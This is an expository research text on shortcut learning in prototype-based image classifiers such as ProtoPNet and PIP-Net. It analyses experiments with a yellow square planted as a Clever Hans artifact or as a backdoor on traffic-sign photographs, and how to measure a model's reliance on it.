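# Shortcut learning from planted artifacts in prototype-based image classifiers

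## How prototype classifiers work and what a shortcut is

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes by comparing parts of each new image with parts of its training images. It might label a photograph "cardinal" because one patch closely matches the head of a cardinal in a training photograph, and it can display both patches as its explanation. Researchers designed these models as an alternative to ordinary image classifiers, whose internal calculations are very hard to follow.

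Like other neural networks, these classifiers can learn to rely on a feature of the training images that has nothing to do with the class. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, deliberately produced such a case by adding a yellow square, resembling a Post-it note, to every stop sign in a set of training photographs. They then trained a prototype classifier to tell stop signs from four other groups of road sign. The model recognised all the stop signs in the test photographs when they also carried the square, but only 6.5% without it, which shows that it relied almost entirely on the square.

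The square is an *artifact*, a feature that tends to appear with a class in the training images but has nothing to do with what the class is. It is a *planted artifact* because the experimenters added it and know where and how often it appears. With an ordinary network, a user would have little chance of noticing the problem before the model failed. A prototype classifier should make the problem easier to notice, because its explanation might include the square. To judge whether it will, we need to know what the model computes.

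### From image to class score

The stop-sign experiment used a model called ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *This Looks Like That*, a 2018 preprint they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, and tested it on 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many later designs modify it.

The calculation starts with a *backbone*, a standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The backbone turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector (128 numbers in the stop-sign experiment) that summarises what the image contains around that position. Chen and colleagues call these vectors patches, since each corresponds roughly to a patch of the picture.

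A *prototype* is one more vector of the same length, which the model learns in training and ties to a patch of a training image. ProtoPNet has a fixed number of prototypes for each class, ten in these experiments. That makes 2,000 for the bird species and 50 for the five groups of road sign. The model compares every prototype with all 49 cells of the grid. For each pair it takes the squared distance $d^2$ between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity value:

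$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, which Gautam and colleagues set to 0.0001, keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. An exact match then gives $\log(10{,}000)$, about 9.2, the highest possible value. The value falls steeply near the prototype, halving to $\log(100)$, about 4.6, at a squared distance of 0.01. At a squared distance of 1, it is about 0.7. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

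Of the 49 values for a prototype, the model keeps only the largest. This is the prototype's *similarity score*, and it measures how strongly the best patch anywhere in the image matches. A second good match elsewhere adds nothing, and the position of the best match makes no difference to the class. (The full grid of values survives only in the heatmaps that the model displays to users, which enlarge it to the size of the image.)

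A last, linear layer adds up the evidence. Writing $s_j$ for the similarity score of prototype $j$ and $w_{kj}$ for the weight that joins it to class $k$, the score for the class is

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j .$$

The standard softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, where a head prototype contributes a similarity of 6.499 and a wing prototype 4.392. After the other prototypes' contributions are added, the woodpecker class has the highest total.

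The same arithmetic shows how much a single prototype can affect the scores. Suppose one of the ten stop-sign prototypes is a vector for the yellow square. On a sign with the square, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2. On a bare sign whose nearest patch lies at a squared distance of 1, the same prototype gives 0.7. Training begins with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between that prototype and every other class. At those weights, removing the square lowers the stop-sign score by 8.5 and raises every rival's score by almost 4.3. The stop sign therefore loses nearly 13 points against each rival, and a 13-point lead between two classes corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to one. The other nine prototypes would have to supply a lot of evidence to offset that loss.

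### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet learns its backbone and its prototypes together in the first stage, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. With $n$ training images, training minimises a sum of three terms,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

in which the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. CrsEnt is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The other two terms shape the space in which the model measures distance:

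$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\;\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\;\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ runs over the patches of image $i$, $p_j$ is a prototype, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of the image's own class. The cluster loss (Clst) takes the smallest distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its class, and averages that over the training set. It is low when every image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its class. The separation loss (Sep) does the same with the prototypes of all the other classes, but with a minus sign, so that training pushes those prototypes away from the image's patches. The negative weights in the last layer also penalize resemblance to other classes, because they lower the correct class's score when a patch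 resembles another class's prototype.

Neither formula specifies which patch should match. A prototype can match a wing or a branch behind the bird, as long as that feature appears only in images of one class.

The second stage, *projection*, ties the prototypes to real images. Until this point a prototype is a free vector and need not correspond to anything in a photograph. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of its class:

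$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains every patch of every training image in that class. From then on the prototype *is* a training patch, as far as the numbers go, and the model can point to the image that it came from. Moving the prototypes might of course spoil the classifications. Chen and colleagues proved that it cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class their formula puts that margin at somewhere between 14 and 16 points, which is a lot to ask, so the theorem is more of a reassurance about confident predictions than a general guarantee.

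In the third stage the backbone and the prototypes stay as they are and the model refits only the last layer. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda\sum_{k}\;\sum_{j:\,p_j\notin P_k}\lvert w_{kj}\rvert$$

The penalty drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted this because negative evidence makes poor explanations. A user learns little from "this is a cardinal because it lacks the patch of a jay". Training can go through the three stages several times. The third stage can also run by itself on a finished model. This is called *last-layer retraining*, and it can rebalance the prototypes with little compute after someone has tampered with them.

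On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same backbone without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six backbones.

### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net*, published by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues in 2023, also adds up prototype matches but learns the prototypes differently. ProtoPNet pulls images of one class towards shared prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues argued that this can group things that look nothing alike, such as a sun and a dog that both mark the same class. PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes first without using the class labels. As Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller note in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), it has no separate store of prototype vectors and instead uses each of the backbone's output channels as a prototype, which gives 768 prototypes with one common backbone. The channel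 values at each grid cell sum to 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can match the others only weakly. Training shows the network two altered versions of the same image and applies an alignment loss, $-\log(z'\cdot z'')$ averaged over the cells, where $z'$ and $z''$ are the channel values for the same patch in the two versions. The loss is zero if both versions assign the patch wholly to the same prototype, and 0.69 if both split it evenly between the same two. A second loss penalises prototypes that never appear in a batch of images, since otherwise every patch could be assigned to the same prototype. After this pretraining, the model uses the class labels to learn a last layer whose weights cannot be negative and are mostly zero. This layer works as a scoring sheet on which each prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains.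 For a bird photograph, about ten prototypes typically contribute to the score of at least one class, and about four contribute to the score of the predicted class. An image without any familiar patch gets a score near zero for every class.

### Interpretable by design

Most explanations of image classifiers are *post hoc*, meaning that a second method estimates which pixels mattered after the classifier has been trained. Chen and colleagues contrasted ProtoPNet with this practice. ProtoPNet's comparisons with prototypes are steps in its calculation, so they wrote that its explanations "are actually used during classification". Nauta and colleagues made a similar case for PIP-Net and concluded that "interpretability-by-design should become the new standard", especially where the stakes are high.

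The architecture guarantees that the weighted similarity scores add up to the class score, which anyone can check, but it doesn't guarantee that people will correctly identify what each prototype responds to. A prototype is a list of numbers, and a person has to infer its meaning from a picture of the training patch with the supposedly relevant area highlighted. Suppose the highlight falls on the lettering of a stop sign, but the prototype encodes a yellow square just below it. The explanation would then be wrong even though the sum is correct. It would lack *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output.

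Researchers still seldom test whether prototype-based explanations are faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, 129 of them from 2025, and examined 101 in detail. Many of the 101 use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as coping with scarce data. Of the 26 that offer explanations by image parts or earlier cases, only four check whether those explanations are faithful.

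### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separate the two classes in these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. An ordinary test set could not expose this, because its stars and moons appeared in the same corners as in training. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, accuracy fell to chance.

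A shortcut works on the training images and on test images from the same source, but fails on images where the feature it relies on no longer goes with the class. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

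The shortcuts a network can learn depend partly on its architecture. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the same shortcut. ProtoPNet also discards position when it keeps only the best match in the grid, but this does not protect it against a yellow square, which looks the same in any position.

For prototype classifiers, it is useful to define a *shortcut* more narrowly, as a decision rule that uses an artifact and fails when the artifact is missing or appears elsewhere. People can still disagree about what counts as an artifact. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model that uses grass as one clue among several is not obviously making a mistake. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, concede that the line between an artifact and a harmless feature often depends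 on what one expects of the model and on expert knowledge of the subject. Planting an artifact avoids this dispute because the added feature, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, is clearly not part of what defines the class.

### Clever Hans artifacts and backdoor artifacts

A *Clever Hans artifact* sits on correctly labelled images of one class. The name comes from a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic. In 1907 it emerged that Hans was reading the questioner's body language, so his answers were right for the wrong reason. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that machine learning researchers seldom formalise the term, and it equates Clever Hans behaviour with reliance on a shortcut. Anders and colleagues reserve the term for artifacts that occur naturally in the data. By their definition, the yellow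 square on correctly labelled stop signs is an imitation of a Clever Hans artifact, but it has the same relation to the labels as a natural one, and that relation is what shapes the training.

To plant a *backdoor artifact*, an attacker adds a mark to some training images and also changes their labels to a wrong class, so that the model later assigns that class to images with the mark. The yellow square was first used this way in *BadNets* (2017). The experimenters put a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower on stop signs and relabelled the signs as speed limits. All three versions of the model classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The experimenters then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

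A Clever Hans square on a stop sign is one useful clue among many, because the red octagon and the lettering also point to the correct label. When the square is a backdoor, the stop sign is labeled as something else, so the square is the only feature in the picture that matches the label. Anders and colleagues therefore expect a backdoor to override the valid features, and a Clever Hans artifact to have a much weaker influence and be harder to detect. A model with a Clever Hans shortcut goes wrong when the mark is absent, which may be most of the time in ordinary use, while a backdoored model can work normally for years until someone adds the mark to an image.

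### The hope of deleting the artifact

ProtoPNet's last layer takes only the similarity scores as input and has no constant term, so an artifact can affect the output only if some prototype responds to it. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) built a repair method on this observation in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. They add that a sufficiently expert and motivated user can easily identify these prototypes from the model's explanations.

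Gautam and colleagues described the remedy that seems to follow. If the model has learned the artifact, at least one prototype of the affected class must reflect it. Finding this *artifact prototype* among the ten and deleting it (*pruning*) should free the model of the artifact. Their journal version, *This looks More Like that* (2023), states more carefully that an artifact prototype should appear if the network is using the artifact for its predictions, whatever else the images contain. Earlier work on backdoors also gave some reason for optimism. *BadNets* had reported neurons in the last convolutional layer of its traffic-sign models that were dedicated to signalling the trigger. If ordinary networks keep an artifact in one place, a network that consists of separate prototypes might too.

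However, this remedy works only under conditions that the architecture does not guarantee. A person has to be able to recognise the square in the picture of the artifact prototype. The artifact also has to be encoded only in the prototypes that the person deletes, and the remaining prototypes have to be sufficient for the model to recognise stop signs. ProtoPNet's ten stop-sign prototypes all use the same backbone, and its losses do not prevent several of them from encoding the yellow square together with the piece of sign next to it.

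## Planting an artifact, and why training picks it up

Gautam and colleagues prepared four versions of one training set, varying how many stop signs carried the yellow square and whether those signs kept their correct labels.

### Four versions of the traffic signs

The photographs come from the LISA traffic sign data set, a collection of video frames from a moving car. Gautam and colleagues merged the 47 kinds of sign into five classes: restriction signs (such as "do not enter" and "no left turn"), speed limits, stop signs, warning signs and yield signs. The stop class includes "stop ahead" signs as well as stop signs. The researchers placed the yellow square at the bottom of the sign.

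| Training set | Share of stop class with the square | Label on the marked signs | Marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-100 | 100% | stop | 1,392 |
| CH-50 | 50% | stop | 696 |
| CH-20 | 20% | stop | about 280 |
| BD-15 | 15% | speed limit | about 210 |

"CH" stands for Clever Hans and "BD" for backdoor. The image counts follow from the 2021 preprint, in which Gautam and colleagues sorted the 1,392 stop-class images of CH-50 into marked and unmarked ones.

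On each set they trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class and a ResNet-34 backbone, a standard 34-layer convolutional network. Training could run for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), but they stopped once training accuracy had levelled off and images lay closer to their own class's prototypes than to those of other classes. Every ten epochs they projected the prototypes onto training patches and then trained the last layer for 20 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by ten every five epochs. After 30 epochs it would be a millionth of its starting value, so the backbone must learn nearly everything early.

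### What an experimenter can vary

The share of marked images determines how well a model can classify using the square alone. In CH-100, every stop sign has a square and no other sign does. In CH-50, a square still guarantees that the sign belongs to the stop class, but a missing square gives very little information about the class. CH-100 therefore tests whether a model learns the sign itself when the square is enough to classify it. CH-50 and CH-20 test whether the square still influences a model that also has to recognise signs without one.

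A few marked training images can be enough to influence a classifier. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added patterns to a few images of one class in three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold. When the pattern was random noise across the whole image, the count rose sharply after one to three marked training images. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed. A model can respond to a mark without depending on it, so an experiment has to measure response and dependence separately.

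The mark can be in a fixed or random position. In the stop-sign sets, the square is always at the bottom of the sign, so the patch that contains it tends to contain the same piece of sign, and a prototype can encode the two together. Random placement would break that link, but it would probably not stop a network from learning the mark. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on one of their collections, the networks learned the pattern even though random shifts of the images moved it around. A fixed position is also realistic for some natural artifacts, such as the text markers on X-ray images that Le and colleagues list among the features prototypes wrongly learn.

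Size and visibility matter because networks don't always rely on the most reliable clue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They made images that each contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The larger they made the circle relative to the square, the more a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-34) relied on the circle. When the circle was large enough, the network relied on it more than on the square even when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

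A mark's contrast has a similar effect. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs and made the digit match the class in almost every training image. They then tested a ResNet-18 on photographs whose digits were unrelated to the class. Its error rate was 11.3% after training with a faint digit and 25.3% with a strong one, compared with about 4% when the training digits had been random. A faint mark would also be harder for a person to spot in the picture of a prototype, so using one tests the inspection as well as the model. Gautam and colleagues used a single conspicuous square and acknowledge that their method still needs testing on other data sets and artifacts.

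An experimenter can also mark several classes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet that learned prototypes for coloured squares on images of half of 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The model has to tell the colours apart, whereas with one marked class it only has to detect a square. The unmarked classes provide a comparison within the same model.

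Finally, the experimenter can keep the labels, as in the three CH sets, or change them, as in BD-15. Changing the labels turns the square into a backdoor.

### How the square lowers the losses

The formulas for ProtoPNet's losses suggest why training picks up the square so readily in CH-100. The explanation below is inferred from those formulas. Gautam and colleagues did not test it directly, which would require retraining the model on marked images with one loss removed at a time.

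Suppose one stop prototype matches the patch with the square. The cluster loss requires only one close match per image, and every stop image in CH-100 contains nearly the same square, so this one prototype brings the loss close to zero for all 1,392 of them. Lettering is harder to match because it varies with distance, viewing angle and light. The "stop ahead" signs make this harder still, because in the United States they are usually yellow diamonds with a small stop-sign symbol and look more like warning signs than stop signs. The square may be the only conspicuous feature that the whole class shares.

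The separation loss penalises a stop prototype only when it comes close to a patch from another class. A prototype for red and white edges would often incur this penalty, because yield and "do not enter" signs are also red and white. A prototype for the yellow square should rarely incur it, because no other class contains the square. But a prototype for plain yellow might match warning signs, which are also yellow. A small yellow square on a stop sign is more distinctive, so the loss favours a prototype that encodes the square together with its surroundings.

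The cross-entropy loss then removes most of the incentive to learn anything else. Suppose the square prototype matches at a squared distance of 0.01, which gives a similarity of 4.6. With the initial last-layer weights of 1 and −0.5, this puts the stop class $1.5\times4.6=6.9$ points ahead of each rival. If all the other prototypes cancel out, the model gives the stop class a probability of 99.6%. Writing $q_y$ for the probability of the correct class, the gradient that drives further learning is

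$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CrsEnt}}{\partial\,\text{score}_y}=q_y-1 .$$

The loss gradient on the correct class's score has size 0.8 when the five classes are tied and 0.004 once the square prototype raises that class's probability to 0.996. The model would then have to learn a stop sign's lettering and shape from a signal 200 times weaker.

The losses also don't require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. All ten stop prototypes start with the same weight, so the cross-entropy loss pulls each one towards whichever patch it already matches best. Because the similarity function is steep near a match, that pull is about 20 times as strong at a squared distance of 0.01 as at a squared distance of 1. A prototype that starts near the square will therefore tend to move closer. Several could end up there, since the cluster loss is already near zero and doesn't pull the spare ones elsewhere.

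### When only some of the signs are marked

The cluster loss changes when some stop signs are bare. Let $f$ be the share of marked images. Let $D$ be the squared distance from the square prototype to the nearest patch of a bare sign, and let $r$ be the squared distance from a lettering prototype to the nearest patch of any stop sign, where $r < D$. The table gives the average cluster loss over the stop class for the invented values $D=1$ and $r=0.2$.

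| Stop prototypes in the model | Average loss | CH-100 | CH-50 | CH-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square only | $(1-f)D$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lettering only | $r$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | $(1-f)r$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Adding a lettering prototype to a model that already has the square doesn't reduce the loss in CH-100, but it cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.10 in CH-50. Cross-entropy loss also pushes the CH-50 model to learn the lettering, because a model that relies only on the square will misclassify bare stop signs, and those errors produce large gradients. We should therefore expect the CH-50 model to learn the real sign, and it did. Its accuracy on bare stop signs was 94.6%, against 6.5% for the CH-100 model.

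Even when a model already has a lettering prototype, adding the square still lowers the loss by $f\times r$, which is 0.10 in CH-50 and 0.04 in CH-20. This reduction shrinks as the backbone gets better at recognising lettering, but the square never raises the loss, because no image of another class has it. Ten prototypes per class leave room for both features. Partial marking should therefore produce a model that doesn't need the square but still responds to it.

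### When the labels change too

In BD-15, about 210 stop signs marked with a square are labeled "speed limit", while nearly 1,200 unmarked ones keep the label "stop". Both groups have the same lettering. Suppose a stop prototype matches this lettering with a similarity of 4.6. At the initial weights, it puts "stop" 6.9 points ahead of "speed limit" on both groups, even though "stop" is now the wrong label for the marked signs. A speed-limit prototype that matches the square perfectly, with a similarity of 9.2, adds 13.8 points in favor of "speed limit". That is enough to cancel two such lettering prototypes, but the stop class has ten prototypes in all.

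Training can make up the difference in at least three ways. More speed-limit prototypes can come to respond to the square. The last layer can give a larger weight to the one prototype that already does. Or the backbone can change the vectors it produces for the lettering whenever a square is nearby, so that the stop prototypes no longer match. The formulas don't determine which of these happens, and more than one could happen at once. Only the larger weight would leave the backdoor in a single prototype that someone could find and delete.

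### Evidence from ordinary networks

Several recent studies examine how networks learn shortcuts, but none trained a ProtoPNet or a similar model. They are still relevant because ProtoPNet trains an ordinary backbone partly with cross-entropy loss.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved for a simple case that a shortcut can keep a network from learning the real rule. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, but the third number agrees with the label in almost every example. A two-layer network first learns to use the third number, and does so exponentially fast. Its predictions on most examples then become so confident that the gradients shrink, as the calculation for CH-100 also suggests. The network ends up almost always right where the shortcut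 holds and almost always wrong where it fails, even after seeing enough data that it would have learned the real rule without the shortcut.

This proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the strings get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with more exceptions, the network did learn the real rule later in training, but with different neurons, and the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept it. This loosely resembles the mixture of square and lettering prototypes expected for CH-50. The difference is that the exceptions in their data contradict the shortcut, whereas a bare stop sign only lacks the square.

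In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) found a similar contrast with real photographs. They put coloured borders on images from ten classes and varied how often the colour matched the class. They then tested a small convolutional network on images without borders.

| How often the border matched the class in training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
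| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, 10% is what guessing would achieve. The largest drop by far came when the last few exceptions disappeared.

They explain this through *weight decay*, a common training setting that continually shrinks a network's weights. They argue that a network first learns a shortcut, which needs large weights, and that weight decay slowly moves it to a solution based on real features, which needs smaller ones. The time this takes should be inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay.

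The evidence for this theory is weaker than that in the table. The timing it predicts did not hold on the images with borders. The small network recognised borderless images best when weight decay was weak, although the theory predicts that a middle setting works best. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, did best at the middle setting. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the species, accuracy on the hardest group stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong also contradict themselves about whether the shortcut or the real solution has the larger weights.

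Even if the theory is right, the stop-sign models were unlikely to stop relying on the square. Truong and Truong lowered the learning rate gradually over 200 epochs, but Gautam and colleagues lowered it so fast that any slow drift away from the square would have stalled within a few dozen epochs.

Tsoy and Konstantinov studied where in a network shortcut learning happens. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, from the input to the final linear layer, and trained pairs of networks side by side. In each pair, some blocks learned from images with the shortcut and others from images without it. By varying which blocks learned from the shortcut images, they estimated how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean test images. They distinguish *encoding*, in which layers make the shortcut available to later layers, from *forgetting*, in which layers lose features that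 would have worked on clean images.

No single block accounted for the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise the pattern as shallow layers encoding the shortcut and deep layers forgetting the real features, but most of the encoding happened after the second of the six blocks. In a ResNet-18 with the strong corner digit, 87% of it happened in the third, fourth and fifth blocks. With photographs of faces, where the shortcut linked hair colour to gender, the fifth block alone accounted for 65%. Forgetting was more consistently late, with the final linear layer contributing 76% of it in the corner-digit experiment and 80% with the faces. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classifiers, gives some support, as misleading background sounds already affected results based on the first layer's output and the effect grew in later layers.

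If ProtoPNet's backbone behaves the same way, it encodes the yellow square before the image reaches any prototype. Deleting one prototype would then leave that encoding available to the others.

The late forgetting suggests that a new last layer could recover much of what was lost, though perhaps less in ProtoPNet than in a ResNet-18. In the corner-digit experiment, a ResNet-18 with only its final layer trained on clean images kept only about a quarter of the extra errors, but that layer could use 512 features from the backbone. ProtoPNet's last layer receives only the prototypes' similarity scores. The stop-sign models have 50 of these, and just ten come from stop prototypes. If all ten respond mainly to the square, the last layer has little else from which to recognise a bare stop sign, even if the backbone still encodes the lettering.

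## Measuring reliance with artifact and clean test sets

Gautam and colleagues measured how much each model depended on the yellow square by testing it twice on the same road signs. They inserted the square into every stop-class image in the *artifact test set* and left it out of the *clean test set*. The two sets are otherwise identical, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the square. The table gives the share of stop-class images that each model labelled "stop".

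| Training set | With the square | Without the square | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-100 | 100% | 6.5% | 93.5 |
| CH-50 | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| CH-20 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 3.9 |
| BD-15 | 1.0% | 96.0% | −95.0 |

(One sentence of the 2021 preprint has 6.3% instead of 6.5%. The preprint's own table and the 2023 journal version by Gautam and colleagues both have 6.5%.)

The CH-100 model's 6.5% accuracy is well below the 20% it would get by picking one of the five classes at random. Its training data had no stop signs without the square, so it probably learned to treat a missing square as evidence for some other class.

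The CH-50 and CH-20 models recognise most stop signs without the square. Adding the square removes all of the CH-50 model's errors on stop signs and nearly all of the CH-20 model's.

In BD-15 the square has the opposite effect because it is paired with the speed-limit label. This model has the highest accuracy of the four on signs without the square, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, yet it misses 99% of signs with the square. Gautam and colleagues report that the model classified most of these as speed limits, but they don't give the exact share. That number would help in checking for a backdoor, because a square can also make a sign hard to recognise without pushing the model towards one particular class.

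### What a small gap can hide

The gaps of 5.4 and 3.9 points are about as large as they could be, so their small size is not evidence of weak reliance. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gap on stop signs can't exceed the error rate on signs without the square. The CH-50 model misclassified 5.4% of those signs, and adding the square corrected every error. A model that responded far more strongly to the square would have produced the same results. Comparing class scores or probabilities with and without the square, as Yang and colleagues did with their rare patterns, would avoid this ceiling.

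Gautam and colleagues put the square only on stop signs, so the Clever Hans tests also don't measure how often it causes signs from the other four classes, such as yield signs or speed limits, to be classified as stop signs. For a car, this is a different kind of failure from missing a stop sign. There is some reason to expect this error from ProtoPNet, because a prototype that matches the square adds to the stop score whatever sign the square is on. However, the sign's own prototypes might outweigh it, or the prototype might match the square only when part of a stop sign surrounds it.

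The BD-15 test does cover the equivalent case. It places the square on signs from outside the class that the square indicates, and the square changes nearly all the predictions. That result doesn't carry over to the Clever Hans models, because only the BD-15 labels forced the model to follow the square over the rest of the sign.

### Testing every combination

An artifact's *target class* is the class it appears with in training, which is the stop class in the CH sets and the speed-limit class in BD-15. A fuller design tests the target class and the other classes, each with and without the artifact.

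| Test images | Without the artifact | With the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | How often the model recognises the class unaided ($R_0$) | How often it recognises the class with the artifact's help ($R_1$) |
| Other classes | How often it wrongly predicts the target class anyway ($F_0$) | How often it does so when the artifact is present ($F_1$) |

The difference $R_1-R_0$ measures how many correct answers depend on the artifact, and $F_1-F_0$ measures how many false alarms the artifact causes. The Clever Hans tests provide only $R_1$ and $R_0$.

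The same four measurements are needed for a baseline model with identical settings and training photographs but no squares. A pasted square can hide part of a sign or simply look odd, so it may change a few answers even in a model that has never seen one. Subtracting the baseline's differences removes that effect:

$$(R_1-R_0)-(R_1^{\text{base}}-R_0^{\text{base}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad(F_1-F_0)-(F_1^{\text{base}}-F_0^{\text{base}}).$$

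A baseline also shows how much the artifact lowered accuracy on bare signs. The CH-50 model misses 5.4% of them, but a model trained on clean images might miss nearly as many. Gautam and colleagues report no such model. The BD-15 model is a rough substitute, since it was trained on nearly 1,200 correctly labelled bare stop signs. It scores 96.0%, so if a clean-trained model did equally well, marking half the stop signs would have lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points.

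Some recent work controls for the training data more strictly. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested a method that makes image classifiers less sensitive to backgrounds by training them on objects pasted into random scenes. Because those varied images might help regardless of the method, they also trained a control on the same images, with the same amount of computation but an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

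Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models and a clean-trained baseline each classify 500 stop signs and 500 other signs, once bare and once with a square on every sign. The table shows how often each one predicts "stop".

| Test images | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, bare | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Stop signs, marked | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Other signs, bare | 1% | 1% | 1% |
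| Other signs, marked | 2% | 3% | 60% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy on clean images and similar gaps on stop signs, of 1 and 5 points (2 and 6 after subtracting the baseline's −1). They differ much more on marked signs of other classes, where the square raises the rate of false stop signs by 2 points in Model A and 59 in Model B (1 and 58 after subtracting the baseline). Model B's results on stop signs are close to those of the real CH-50 model, but we cannot tell from the published pair of accuracies whether the CH-50 model also resembles Model B on other signs.

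### Sampling error and repeated runs

The precision of the 94.6% accuracy depends on the number of test images, which we have to infer. The training set has 1,392 stop-class images, so if Gautam and colleagues used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, the test set has about 597. This fits their results well. The one change in accuracy they print to two decimals, a drop of 78.39 points after deleting two prototypes, matches 468 out of 597 images. Their other stop-sign accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of images out of 597, but the stray 6.3% does not.

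On that assumption the CH-50 model recognised 565 of the 597 bare signs. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.946\times0.054}{597}}\approx0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.8% to 96.4%, which includes the CH-20 model's 95.8% and the BD-15 model's 96.0%. These accuracies on bare signs give no good reason to rank the three models.

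The images are not independent, though, because one physical sign can appear in many video frames. Suppose, for illustration, that each sign appears in ten frames and the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. The test would then be only as precise as one with about 60 independent images, and the standard error would rise to 2.9 points.

The gap between the two test sets is easier to judge because both contain the same photographs. If there are 597 of them, removing the square changed 32 of the CH-50 model's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 32 going this way would be about one in four billion. But the number of separate signs matters more here than the number of photographs. If the 32 photographs showed only four physical signs, the fair comparison would be four changes in this direction,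 which has a probability of one in sixteen.

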